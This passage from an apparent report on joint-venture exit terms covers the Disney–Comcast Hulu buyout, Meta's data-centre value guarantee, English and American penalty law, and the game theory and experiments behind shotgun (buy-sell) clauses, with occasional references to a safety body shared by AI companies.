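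Comcast was handing control to the firm that would later buy its shares, so a fair appraisal alone would not protect it. Disney could, for example, have had Hulu ask its owners for large amounts of new money, which would have shrunk Comcast's share if Comcast chose not to contribute. The agreement therefore let Hulu raise no more than $1.5 billion a year from its owners, and Hulu had to borrow anything further without changing the shareholdings. Comcast's share could never fall below 21%, which guaranteed it at least $5.8 billion.

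The agreement protected Disney less well against Comcast. NBCUniversal could end most of its programme licences to Hulu after three years, and could show some of the same programmes on its own streaming service sooner. If Hulu lost viewers as a result, Comcast would bear none of the loss in value below $27.5 billion. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the arrangement also let Comcast press Disney, its competitor, over timing and money.

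NBCUniversal exercised the put on 1 November 2023, two months before the date in the original agreement. That December, Disney paid about $8.6 billion, which was NBCUniversal's 33% share of the guaranteed value less the money NBCUniversal still owed for Hulu's funding. The appraisers then had to determine Hulu's value on 30 September 2023, a date Disney (2023) gave when it announced the purchase. Because that date was before NBCUniversal exercised the put, neither side could change the price by what it did to Hulu afterwards.

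Disney's appraiser, J.P. Morgan, valued Hulu at less than $27.5 billion, while Comcast's, Morgan Stanley, valued it at more than $40 billion, according to NewscastStudio's *Disney could own as much as $5B more for rest of Hulu* (2024). The partners brought in a third bank, RBC Capital. In May 2024, they also began a confidential arbitration over the appraisal process.

Part of the gap may have come from what each side counted as "value". TheWrap's *Disney Could Pay Up to $5 Billion More for Comcast’s Hulu Stake* recalled that Comcast's chief executive, Brian Roberts, had argued that Hulu's synergies alone could be worth $30 billion. Synergies are the extra profits a particular owner can make by combining a business with others it owns. An appraiser who counts them will reach a much higher figure than one who asks what an ordinary buyer would pay. Because the arbitration was confidential,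 outsiders can't tell how much this mattered.

The process ended on 9 June 2025, more than 19 months after NBCUniversal gave notice. Disney's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, put the additional payment to Comcast at $438.7 million. This implies a total value of about $28.8 billion for Hulu, 5% above the floor. If the final value had matched the figure from NBCUniversal's appraiser, the additional payment would have been roughly $5 billion, more than ten times what Comcast received.

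Disney paid about $9 billion in cash for the stake. It also agreed to give NBCUniversal half of the tax savings from the purchase, generally over 15 years, according to Disney's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

The floor did not raise the final price, since the appraisal came out above it. But it protected Comcast against a low appraisal, and it let Disney pay most of the money while the banks were still arguing. With only an appraisal clause, Comcast could have waited until 2025 for all of it. The delay probably hurt Disney too, because its chief executive said that completing the purchase would let Disney integrate Hulu more closely with its other streaming services.

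### Whether the buyer can pay

A put option protects its holder only if the other partner can pay. Shortly after NBCUniversal gave notice, Fortune (2023) reported that Disney had about $11.5 billion in cash and could borrow another $10.5 billion under existing credit lines. The first payment alone equaled three quarters of that cash. A smaller company with the same obligation might have had to sell other businesses, or might have failed to pay.

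Partners are most likely to use a put with a floor or fixed price when the venture is in trouble, and its problems may be hurting the buyer too. Fiat's put option over Fiat Auto became this kind of burden for General Motors, which paid Fiat about $2 billion in 2005 to cancel the option rather than buy a struggling carmaker.

If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller is left with a legal claim and shares it no longer wants. It can reduce this risk by asking for a bank guarantee, a promise of payment from the buyer's parent company, or money set aside in advance. Each is a burden on the buyer from the day it signs, even if the seller never uses the put. Payment by instalments is cheaper for the buyer but makes the seller the buyer's creditor.

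The joint venture could sometimes buy the shares itself, but company law may limit this to protect the venture's creditors. In Germany, partners have broad freedom to agree on options and valuation methods, subject to rules on preserving the company's capital, as Gerling, Krämer and colleagues (2025) explain in the German chapter of *Joint Ventures 2025*. Competition and foreign-investment authorities may also have to approve a buyout, which can delay or prevent it. A partner that can't raise the money or get permission to buy can't use its call option.

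### Meta's right to leave a data centre

A partner can also pay for a right to leave that involves no sale of shares. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a venture to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. Meta will also be the tenant, on initial leases of only four years, with options to extend. The property news site Bisnow notes that leases on data centres this size typically run at least ten years.

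Short leases suit Meta, which can't know how much computing it will need in the 2030s, but they put the venture and its lenders at risk. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. Meta (2025) said the guarantee was meant to "balance this optionality", meaning its freedom to leave.

Meta (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that the guarantee covers a total value of about $28 billion, which declines over time. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay up to the difference between the property's guaranteed value and its market value. For example, if Meta ended all the leases before the guaranteed value had fallen, it could owe $8 billion if the campus was then worth $20 billion, but would owe nothing if the campus was worth $30 billion.

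This seems to be a good way to price an exit, because the charge depends on the damage that leaving does. A company pays nothing if it stays or if its departure harms nobody. Meta had recorded no liability for the guarantee by the end of March 2026, because it considered a payment unlikely. Yet the guarantee made "all the difference" to the lenders competing for the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

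The example is a limited model for joint ventures because the guarantee concerns Meta's leases, and ending them would not by itself end its 20% ownership. The method also relies on a market for data centres to measure the lost value. If an AI company left a shared safety body, much of the loss might fall on the public, and no appraiser could measure that from market prices. The partners would have to agree on a sum in advance, and a court might later have to decide whether it was enforceable.

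### A lower price for a partner at fault

Many agreements require a partner that breaches the contract to sell its shares to the other partner for less than they are worth. If an appraiser values those shares at $40 million and the agreement sets a 25% discount, the other partner pays $30 million. The discount discourages breaches and gives the innocent partner some compensation without a lawsuit. But because the innocent partner gains $10 million, it also has an incentive to accuse the other of a breach or to provoke one.

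Courts in England and the United States enforce many such terms but refuse to enforce penalties. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi had sold Cavendish a large part of his stake in an advertising group, to be paid for in instalments, and promised not to compete with the business. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments, and Cavendish could use a call option to buy the rest of his shares at a reduced price.

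The court upheld both terms. It first asks whether a term is part of the basic bargain or a "secondary obligation", meaning a consequence of breaking the contract. Only a secondary obligation can be a penalty, and it is one if the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance, as quoted by Blackstone Chambers, a set of barristers.

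The judges treated the lost instalments as a price adjustment and the forced sale as a call option, so both were part of the basic bargain. The law firm CMS thinks they also tested the terms as if they were secondary obligations. The lost instalments bore no relation to the harm a breach would cause, but this did not matter. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judges reasoned that much of the business's value was goodwill that depended on Makdessi's loyalty. Cavendish was entitled to pay less for the business without that loyalty.

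English law gives partners considerable room in drafting an exit term. If the contract forbids a partner to leave and charges it $10 million for leaving, the payment is a consequence of breach, and a court can ask whether it is excessive. The same $10 million is the price of a right if the contract allows the partner to leave by paying it. Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Barry Beavis* quotes the judges' view that such a payment "cannot be a penalty". But courts look at the substance of the agreement, so changing the wording alone may not save a harsh term.

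American courts generally tie the sum more closely to the expected loss. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, partners may fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. A flat 25% discount for every breach could be hard to defend under this test, because the partner in breach would lose the same amount for a late report as for stealing a trade secret. The discount would also grow with the value of the business, even if the harm from a breach stayed the same.

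The result can depend on the form of the company. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, the type Gomtsyan studied, expressly lets the owners agree on penalties for a member that breaks the operating agreement, including the forced sale or forfeiture of its stake. Partners that choose this form can therefore set a heavier penalty for a breach than the ordinary American rule on damages might allow.

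## Shotgun clauses: how the price is named and who ends up owning the business

Under a shotgun clause, one partner (the proposer) names a price and the other (the chooser) decides whether to buy or sell at it, so the partners need no formula or appraiser. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) lists several ventures with such a clause, including the German television channel VOX (a partnership between CLT-UFA and News Corporation) and a chain of Levi's shops. Partners often delay triggering the clause because each would rather choose than propose, but the process moves quickly once one triggers it.

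### From notice to closing

After a deadlock, and sometimes a cooling-off period, either partner may serve an irrevocable notice. The notice states a single price, at which the sender offers either to sell all its own shares or to buy all of the other partner's. The recipient chooses whether to buy or sell. It commonly has a few weeks to answer, and the buyer has a few more to pay. If the recipient doesn't answer, it usually has to sell.

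Suppose the sensor maker in the pump venture names a price of $45 million for a half share. The pump maker can pay that price for the sensor maker's half and own the whole business, or sell its own half for the same price and leave. It buys, because half the business is worth $50 million to it.

The shotgun clause comes from a way of sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses a piece. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) traces written accounts of the method back nearly 3,000 years. The Greek poet Hesiod described a rather unfair version between Prometheus and Zeus, and a Welsh legal code of about the year 1000 used the method to settle inheritances. A business is hard to cut in half, so the proposer divides it into two packages. One is the whole business, with a duty to pay for half of it, and the other is the payment.

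A proposer can protect itself by naming exactly what the whole business is worth to it. If that is $80 million, it either sells its half for $40 million or buys the other half for $40 million and owns a business it values at $80 million. Either way, it ends up with a net value of $40 million. The chooser can also always secure at least half of its own valuation. But a proposer willing to take a risk can usually do better on average by naming a different price.

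### Why the proposer doesn't name its true value

The economist Preston McAfee analysed this problem in 1992, and de Frutos and Kittsteiner restate his model. In it, two partners each own half of a business. Each knows how much the whole business would be worth to itself, but not how much it would be worth to the other. The two values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which both partners know.

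Let v be the proposer's value and p the price it names for the whole business, so a half share costs p/2. The chooser buys if its own value is above p and sells if it is below. Let F(p) be the probability that the chooser's value is below p. The proposer then becomes the owner with probability F(p) and is left with v − p/2. Otherwise it sells and receives p/2. On average it gets

(v − p/2)F(p) + (p/2)(1 − F(p)) = (v − p)F(p) + p/2.

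Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with 1 standing for, say, $100 million. Then F(p) is p, and the proposer's average payoff is vp − p² + p/2. The payoff is highest where its slope, v − 2p + 1/2, equals zero, so the best price is p = v/2 + 1/4.

A proposer names its true value only if that value is 0.5. Otherwise, it names a price between its own value and 0.5. A proposer that values the business highly will probably buy, because most choosers would value it less and would sell, so the proposer wants a low price. A proposer with a low value will probably sell, so it wants a high price. McAfee showed that the same holds for other distributions that meet some standard conditions, with the median in place of 0.5.

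This can leave the business with the partner that values it less. Suppose it is worth 0.8 to partner A and 0.7 to partner B. If A proposes, it names 0.65. B values the business at more than that, so B buys A's half for 0.325, and 0.1 of value is lost. A made no mistake, given what it knew, because naming 0.65 earns it 0.4225 on average over all the choosers it might have faced, while naming its true value would earn 0.4.

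If the partners swap roles, B names 0.6, and A buys B's half for 0.3. B has still named a price below its true valuation, but this time the business goes to the partner that values it more, which economists call an efficient outcome.

When both values are low, the proposer may instead buy a business that the other partner values more. For example, a proposer with a value of 0.2 names 0.35, and a chooser with a value of 0.3 sells. If the partner with 0.3 had proposed, that partner would have ended up with the business. When one value is above 0.5 and the other below, the partner with the higher value gets the business whoever proposes. The business therefore always goes to the partner who values it more if the one whose value is closer to 0.5 names the price.

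In this example, the wrong partner gets the business one time in eight, usually when the two values are fairly close, so the loss is modest. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that the clause loses 6.25% of what the partners could gain from an efficient break-up, assuming that both can afford to buy and that neither knows much about the other's plans.

### Why it is better to choose

The chooser sees the price before deciding whether to buy or sell, while the proposer has to set it by guessing how much the chooser values the business. If the partners' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a partner who values the business at 0.8 can expect a payoff of 0.55 as chooser but only 0.4225 as proposer. Averaged over all possible valuations, the chooser gets about 0.39 and the proposer about 0.27.

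The advantage is smallest for a partner whose value is in the middle. The price always lies between the proposer's value and 0.5, so a chooser with a value near 0.5 gains little by buying or selling. A chooser with a very high value nearly always buys for much less than the business is worth to it, and one with a very low value nearly always sells for much more.

All of this depends on the proposer not knowing what the business is worth to the other partner. If the pump maker knew that the whole business was worth $80 million to the sensor maker, it could name a price just above that. The sensor maker would sell its half for slightly more than $40 million, and the pump maker would keep almost all of the gain from taking sole control. De Frutos and Kittsteiner cite earlier work showing that partners who know each other's valuations prefer to be the one who names the price.

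The usual wording doesn't say which partner has to propose, or what happens if both name a price at once or neither does. In *Hotoyan v Jansezian*, a 1999 case in Ontario, two partners went to court over which of them had to go first.

### Paying for the right to choose

De Frutos and Kittsteiner's solution is to let the partners bid for the chooser's role. The bids rise together until one partner drops out. That partner becomes the proposer, and the other pays it the amount at which the bidding stopped. The shotgun clause then works as usual.

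Partners with very high or very low values gain most from choosing, so they stay in longest. The partner whose value is closer to the middle drops out first, and that partner is the one who should propose.

The bidding also changes the price B names. If values are spread evenly, B, which values the business at 0.7, drops out when the bids reach 0.075. It has learned that A's value is either above 0.7 or below 0.3, with equal probability. At any price in between, B is as likely to buy as to sell, so it no longer gains by moving the price in either direction and names its true value, 0.7. A, which paid 0.075 for the right to choose, buys B's half for 0.35, and the business goes to the partner that values it more.

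If the partners waited for each other to propose, the one whose valuation is nearer the middle would eventually give in, and the business would still go to the partner who values it more. But the delay would hurt them both, whereas in the bidding any money one partner pays goes to the other. In de Frutos and Kittsteiner's model, both partners therefore prefer to start bidding at once, whatever their valuations.

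Telewest and Comcast may have made a bargain of this kind. Each owned half of Cable London, a British cable franchise. In February 1998, after 16 years of partnership, Comcast announced plans to sell its cable interest to the NTL group. In August a Telewest spokesman said that the partners had "solved an ambiguity in the original ownership agreement". They agreed that Comcast, or NTL once it had taken over, would name a price by the end of September 1999, and Telewest would have to buy or sell at that price. Telewest bought in August 1999 for about £428 million.

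Telewest also agreed to acquire another business, Birmingham Cable, for £125 million. De Frutos and Kittsteiner infer that the sums in the two deals included a payment for letting Telewest choose, but they cite no separate payment. The case does show that two large companies with a shotgun clause settled by negotiation who would name the price.

### Letting both partners name a price

The partners could also avoid the problem by setting their prices before they know their roles. Van Essen and Wooders propose that each partner write down a price and that a coin toss then decide who is the proposer. The partner that wrote the higher price buys the other's half at the proposer's price.

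Both partners still misstate their values, but they do so by the same rule, so the one with the higher value always writes the higher price. The coin toss has to come after the partners set their prices, because if they knew their roles beforehand, the ordinary shotgun problem would return. Van Essen and Wooders think lawyers might accept this version more readily than an auction because it keeps the roles of proposer and chooser.

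A sealed-bid auction between the partners works similarly. In its simplest form, each partner submits one bid for the whole business, and the higher bidder gets the business and pays half of its bid to the other partner. If the partners' values for the business are spread evenly, each bids two thirds of its own value. The table compares the methods when A values the business at 0.8 and B values it at 0.7. The last two columns give what each partner has at the end, counting the business and the payments.

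| Method | Price or bids for the whole business | New owner | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun, A proposes | 0.65 | B | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Shotgun, B proposes | 0.60 | A | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bidding for the right to choose | 0.70, after A pays B 0.075 | A | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Both write a price, coin picks A's | 0.70 | A | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Both write a price, coin picks B's | 0.63 | A | 0.48 | 0.32 |
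| Sealed-bid auction | A bids 0.53, B bids 0.47 | A | 0.53 | 0.27 |

An auction can do worse than a shotgun clause when one partner knows something that affects what the business is worth to both. For example, the partner that runs the factory may know that its machines are wearing out. Moldovanu's (2002) survey of such cases, *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle to an efficient break-up. When each partner's value does not depend on what the other knows, the main obstacle is unequal shares.

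De Frutos and Kittsteiner work through an example in which only one partner is informed. If the business always went to the partner who values it more, it would be worth 0.583 on average. A shotgun clause in which the informed partner names the price achieves 0.580, an auction 0.526 and a coin toss 0.5. In the auction, the uninformed partner tends to win when the informed partner has bid low because the business is poor, and the uninformed partner would then do better to keep its half.

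Under the shotgun clause, the informed partner names 0.4 whenever its value is low, and the other partner buys; it names 0.6 whenever its value is high, and the other partner sells. The business goes to either partner at random only in between, where the two values are so close that little is lost. This works only if the informed partner proposes. In this model, the uninformed partner would rather go to court than name a price.

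### How unequal the shares can be

Lawyers generally recommend shotgun clauses only for partners with roughly equal shares. Economists have asked more broadly whether any method could dissolve an unequal partnership efficiently. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) look for a method that gives the business to the partner who values it most. Each partner, already knowing how much it values the business, must also expect to do at least as well as it would by keeping its share. The partners' payments must balance, with no money from outside.

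Such a method exists if no partner's share is too large. For two partners with shares r₁ and r₂, whose valuations of the business are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition is r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3. Each partner must therefore own between about 21% and 79% of the business.

Unequal shares cause trouble because the partners know in advance who will buy and who will sell. A firm that owns the whole business can only sell, so it gains by exaggerating what the business is worth to it, while the buyer gains by understating what it would be worth to them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary method can always overcome this without outside money. When two partners own half each, either may end up buying, so a partner that exaggerates the value risks paying too much, and one that understates it risks selling for too little.

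Clorox's 80% of the Glad venture and Procter & Gamble's 20% would fall just outside the range, but that means little because the limits depend on how the values are distributed. Cramton and colleagues show that for any division of shares short of sole ownership, some distribution makes an efficient break-up possible.

The simple auction fails at a lower ownership share. With two partners and evenly spread values, it works only if neither owns more than 57.7%. The loser receives half of the winning bid regardless of its share, so a partner that lost with 70% would give up part of its stake for nothing. Cramton and colleagues correct this by having the smaller owner pay the larger one before the bidding, and the winner then pay the difference between the two bids. In a 70:30 venture, under the same assumption about values, the first payment would be 10% of the highest possible value, or $10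 million if that value is $100 million.

That sum is hard to write into a contract because it depends on the distribution of the partners' valuations of the business as well as on their shares. Cramton and colleagues call this disappointing, since the auction's designer probably knows less about those valuations than the partners do.

### Signing before anyone knows who will want the business

*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) proves that the limits on shares disappear if the partners commit themselves before they learn their values. As long as all the values come from the same distribution, some method can then dissolve the partnership efficiently without outside money, for any division of shares and any number of partners. The paper credits the result to a 2025 paper by Ravi Jagadeesan and Alexis Tordjman.

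A partner may be willing to join the arrangement before it learns how much the business is worth to it, but not afterward. Suppose a partner owns 90% of the shares and values the business at 0.9, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has the higher value 90% of the time, so on average it can expect to end up with about as much of the business as it already owns. It therefore has little to gain from taking part, and the other partner cannot afford to pay it enough to agree. Before it learns its value, the same partner also has to consider the cases in which the business turns out to be worth little to it and it would gladly sell. Averaged over all cases, the arrangement is worth joining.

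This is a good reason to write a binding break-up rule into the founding agreement. If a partner may opt out after learning how much the business is worth to it, the earlier limits on efficient exit apply again. A binding rule also lets partners divide the shares according to what each contributes, without worrying that an 85:15 split will make an efficient exit impossible.

But signing early does not fix an ordinary shotgun clause, because the proposer will know its own value when it names a price and will still misstate that value. The result applies to a specially designed system of payments in which each partner always does best by reporting its true value. In the version that Le and colleagues describe, the partners can pay in more than they receive, so they would also have to decide in advance who keeps the excess.

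The assumption that all values come from the same distribution may be harder to satisfy. The pump venture's factory stands on the pump maker's land, so both partners can guess when they sign which of them will probably value the business more. The result is more relevant to ventures whose partners contribute similar things and cannot tell which of them will want to continue.

If the partners missed that chance, a simpler rule can still limit the loss of value. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Blumrosen and Dobzinski, 2018) shows that trading at a price fixed without regard to what the partners report secures at least 63% of the best possible value on average, for any number of partners and any shares. The guarantee covers even the worst distributions of the partners' values, so it looks weak in ordinary cases. With two partners and evenly spread values, choosing the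 owner by coin toss already secures 75%.

### More than two partners

The standard shotgun clause is unclear when there are three partners. If one names a price and both of the others want to buy, the clause does not settle who gets the shares. If one of the others wants to buy and the other wants to sell, it does not settle who owes money to whom. This is less of a problem in ordinary business, since about 80% of the American joint ventures in one sample that de Frutos and Kittsteiner cite had only two partners. A safety body shared by rival AI companies would probably have more.

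Auctions extend easily to larger groups, but a simple auction then works only if the partners own almost equal shares. With 20 partners and evenly spread values, nobody can own more than 5.54%, barely above an equal share of 5%. If the auction includes the payments to larger owners that Cramton and colleagues add, one partner could own as much as 82%.

These methods leave a single owner. *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (Danino, Koren and Madmon, 2024) presents a version designed for companies that want fewer owners but still several. "BMBY", short for "buy me or I buy you", is another name for a shotgun clause.

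Suppose four partners each own 25% of a company, and they value the whole company at $100 million, $80 million, $60 million and $40 million. They agree to aim for two owners, and each submits a sealed bid. The second-highest bid, $80 million, becomes the price, so a quarter of the company costs $20 million. The highest bidder buys and the two lowest sell. A lottery decides whether the second-highest bidder buys or sells, with a 50% chance of each because the top two bidders began with half of the shares. The top two bidders end up with half the company each if the second-highest bidder buys, and the highest bidder owns everything if it sells.

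The lottery removes the second bidder's incentive to misstate its value. Its bid sets the price, so it would bid higher if it knew it would sell and lower if it knew it would buy. Because it is equally likely to buy or sell the same number of shares, it expects to gain nothing from either. The other partners cannot gain by misstating their values, and no group of partners can all gain by doing so together. The owners that remain hold shares in the same proportions to one another as before.

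The advantage for an AI safety body would be that the companies that valued it least could leave while the rest carried on. But the owners would have to decide beforehand how many of them should remain, and those that stayed would have to buy out those that left, so a company that had lost interest could leave with a payment from its more committed rivals.

### When the partners should have stayed together

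All of these methods rest on the assumption that the partnership ought to end. *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes* (Fershtman and Szabadi, 2020) drops this assumption. In its basic model, a business run by both partners is worth the sum of their separate values minus k, the damage from the dispute. The partners should always stay together if k is zero and always part if k is 1.

In the earlier example, A and B have values of 0.8 and 0.7. If the dispute costs 0.3, the business is worth 1.2 under joint ownership (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3) and at most 0.8 under one owner. A shotgun clause would then lose at least 0.4, because the chooser can only buy or sell, and either choice ends joint ownership. If B ended up with the business instead of A, the loss would grow by only 0.1. If the dispute costs 0.75, joint ownership is worth 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 the business is worth under A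 alone, so A should take over.

Fershtman and Szabadi show that when a dispute is mild, no procedure can guarantee without outside money that the venture ends only when it should, whatever the partners' shares. In a 50:50 venture with evenly spread values, such a procedure becomes possible only when the damage from the dispute reaches about 0.347. If the damage is only 0.2, the payments needed to get honest answers from the partners average about 0.08, but the partners would pay at most 0.04 to take part.

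In a mild dispute, the way the price is set matters less than whether the clause applies. A narrow definition of deadlock and a serious attempt at mediation could save more value than the best auction. These models also include only the business's value to its owners, so a procedure could be fully efficient for two AI companies and still close a safety body that the public needed.

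## Why shotgun clauses are rarely used, and whom they favour

Many partners sign shotgun clauses, but few trigger them. In a survey that the US National Association of Real Estate Investment Trusts reported in 2007, all 33 members that replied had such clauses in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. Two leading American property lawyers said much the same to Brooks, Landeo and Spier, who caution in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2009) that the survey does not show why the clauses are rarely used. The events that allow a partner to use the clause may seldom have happened, or the partners may have parted another way.

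The sample is small and covers one industry, but the pattern seems to hold more widely. *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (Fleischer and Schneider, 2012) reports that partners in England and France also rarely trigger these clauses.

### Why a plain offer can pay better

A shotgun clause usually allows a partner to name a price but doesn't require it to. A partner that wants to end the venture can instead make a plain offer to buy the other's shares or sell its own, which the other may refuse. Brooks and colleagues argue that the plain offer is usually more profitable for the partner making it. Refusal would leave both partners stuck in the venture, so the other may accept poor terms to get out.

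Suppose a 50:50 venture is worth nothing while the partners stay together but $2 million to either as sole owner, and both know this. Under a shotgun clause, the proposer's best price for a half share is $1 million, which leaves each partner with $1 million. With a plain offer, the proposer could buy the other half for almost nothing and keep nearly all of the $2 million.

When only one partner knows what the business is worth, plain offers can fail. In Brooks and colleagues' main example, a 50:50 venture is worth 150 with probability 3/4 and 400 with probability 1/4. Sole ownership by either partner adds 100. Suppose the uninformed partner can make one offer.

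Its best choice is to offer 75 for the other half. If the venture is worth 150, the informed partner's half is worth 75, so it accepts. The uninformed partner then owns a business worth 250, for which it paid 75. If the venture is worth 400, the informed partner's half is worth 200, so it refuses, and the uninformed partner keeps its own half, also worth 200. On average the uninformed partner gets

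0.75 × 175 + 0.25 × 200 = 181.25.

A quarter of the time, the refusal costs the partners the 100 they would have gained by parting, an expected loss of 25. The uninformed partner could prevent this by offering to sell its own half for 175, which the informed partner would accept at either value. But it expects to get 6.25 more from the offer that risks refusal, so it makes that offer despite the larger joint loss. A shotgun offer would also avoid the loss, but the best shotgun price, 125, would leave the uninformed partner with only 125.

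An informed partner can take the whole gain without any risk of refusal. It offers to sell its half for 175 if the venture is worth 150, and to buy the other half for 200 if the venture is worth 400. The uninformed partner can accept either offer, since neither could leave it worse off than staying.

The model predicts no shotgun offers when the business has only two possible values. When the value can lie anywhere in a range, an informed partner sometimes prefers a shotgun offer to a plain one. The other partner has to refuse some plain offers, because otherwise the informed partner would always misstate the value. It refuses most often when the price suggests a value near the middle of the range, and in those cases the informed partner does better with a shotgun offer, which secures it half of the gain.

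That middle range can be wide. Suppose the joint venture could be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, and sole ownership adds $10 million. By Brooks and colleagues' formula, an informed partner with half the shares would make a shotgun offer whenever the venture was worth between about $14 million and $86 million. If sole ownership added more than about $36 million, that partner would never make one. The model therefore gives uninformed partners a good reason to avoid the clause, but gives informed partners a weaker one when they have little to gain from parting. In practice, such partners may not bother to part.

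### Plain offers in the laboratory

Brooks and colleagues tested their example on 116 students at the University of Alberta. A computer paired the students anonymously, with new pairs in each of 16 rounds, and the researchers paid them according to their results, about $17 on average. In each pair, one student could offer to buy, offer to sell or make a shotgun offer, at one of six prices. The researchers set these prices slightly more generously than the model did, because people in such experiments often refuse very lopsided offers. In some sessions both students knew the value of the venture, and in others only one did.

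| Who knew the value | Value of the venture | Plain offers | Pairs that failed to part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 94% | 14% |
| Both | 400 | 91% | 16% |
| Only the student receiving the offer | 150 | 84% | 24% |
| Only the student receiving the offer | 400 | 84% | 51% |
| Only the student making the offer | 150 | 62% | 26% |
| Only the student making the offer | 400 | 72% | 39% |

Most students chose plain offers. As the model predicts, pairs most often failed to reach a deal when an uninformed student made an offer for a valuable business. The most common offer was to buy the other half for 105, and when that half was worth 200, every student refused.

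The model fits other results less well. Even when both students knew the value, about 15% of pairs failed to end their partnership, perhaps because some students rejected offers they thought unfair. Informed students made shotgun offers in 38% of low-value cases and 28% of high-value cases, where the model predicts none. The experiment also ended the round after a refusal, while real partners can make another offer. Brooks and colleagues expect partners to remain reluctant to make shotgun offers even then. A partner that expects a shotgun offer next month will accept slightly less today, so a plain offer still pays a little better.

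They therefore recommend making the clause compulsory when the partners have similar abilities and similar amounts of money.

### Waiting for the other partner to go first

Partners may also leave the clause unused because each is waiting for the other to propose. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) tested this with 36 students. A venture was worth between 400 and 1,000, and sole ownership added 200. Only one student in each pair knew the value. In half of the pairs the informed student had to propose, and in the rest either student could volunteer to.

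When proposing was voluntary, neither student proposed in 24% of cases, twice the rate the theory predicted. Uninformed students earned 389 on average, compared with 453 when the informed student had to propose. These figures are rough, because each version had only one session with 18 people. The theory predicted that informed students would decline to propose more often than uninformed students (72% of the time against 17%), but they declined less often (33% against 63%). The uninformed students seem to have been much more afraid of naming a bad price than the theory assumed.

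Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, explain the reluctance differently. In the model from the previous section, the proposer knows how likely each of the chooser's possible values is, but not the actual value. In Bauch and Riedel's model, the proposer has only a rough idea of those probabilities and judges each price by the worst result it thinks possible. The less it knows about the chooser, the closer its price is to its own value, which is the safe price.

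In the earlier example, a partner with a value of 0.8 named a price of 0.65 and expected 0.4225, slightly more than the safe 0.4. If it thinks its estimate of the chooser's likely values could be off by as much as 0.2 in either direction, it names 0.75 and counts on only 0.4025. Proposing then gains it just 0.0025 over the safe amount, and it would still expect more as chooser. Only partners with very high or very low values gain anything by proposing, and even they would rather wait for the other side to propose.

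Uncertainty also has a benefit. Because proposers name prices closer to their true values, the business goes to the wrong partner less often.

Bauch and Riedel leave plain offers out of their model, so it can explain why partners wait for each other but not why they would separate without using the clause. The real-estate survey fits both explanations, a standoff and a preference for plain offers. The difference matters for drafting because naming a proposer in the agreement would end a standoff but would not stop a partner from making a plain offer first. So far, only the preference for plain offers has been tested directly in an experiment with all three kinds of offer, and the results supported it.

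### Which partner should have to name the price

*Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) examines who should propose the price when the clause is compulsory. It uses the earlier numbers, so the business is worth either 250 or 500 to a sole owner. In theory, an informed proposer names half of the true value, 125 or 250, because a misleading price could leave it selling for too little or paying too much. An uninformed proposer names 125 to be safe. If the business is worth 500, the informed partner buys at that price and ends up with 375 after paying the 125.

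Landeo and Spier conclude from an experiment with 62 students that the better-informed partner should propose, but the results depended on the value of the business. When it was worth 500, the partners split it evenly in 40% of cases if the informed student proposed, but in only 7% if the uninformed student did. When it was worth 250, even splits were more common if the uninformed student proposed, at 82% against 60%. The lower value came up about three times as often, so even splits were also more common overall when the uninformed student proposed, at roughly 63% against 55%.

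The students' earnings support the rule better. Uninformed students received about 166 on average when the informed student had to propose, and about 119 when the uninformed student proposed. Half of the business was worth about 156 on average. The rule seems to protect the uninformed partner, though it does not make the informed one entirely honest. When the business was worth 500, informed students named an average price of 214 for half of it, instead of 250.

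When partners sign, they often cannot tell which of them will know more about the venture's value in ten years, but a court that deals with the deadlock later can. In a 2010 case in British Columbia, the judge said the party best placed to assess the value should normally make the first offer. The buyer had 90 days to find the money, and if it failed despite reasonable efforts, the property would go on the open market. American courts rarely order a shotgun sale.

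The agreement can also reduce what an informed partner gains from its knowledge. It can require each partner to report events that seriously lower the value of the business, or entitle the seller to more money if the buyer soon resells at a higher price. In a 2002 New York case described by Fleischer and Schneider, the managing partner of a property company bought the other half, then had the company sell its building two weeks later for far more. The court held that he had broken his duty to disclose what he knew.

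### When one partner can run the business better

If the partners differ in ability, the rule about who should propose may have to change. In Landeo and Spier's example, a deadlocked venture is worth 400, and both partners know it. The abler partner could raise its value to 500 as sole owner, but the other could not raise it. If the abler partner proposes, it names a price of 201 for a half share. The other sells, since buying would leave it with only 199, and the abler partner keeps 299. If the weaker partner proposes, it names 249, the abler partner buys, and they split the value almost evenly.

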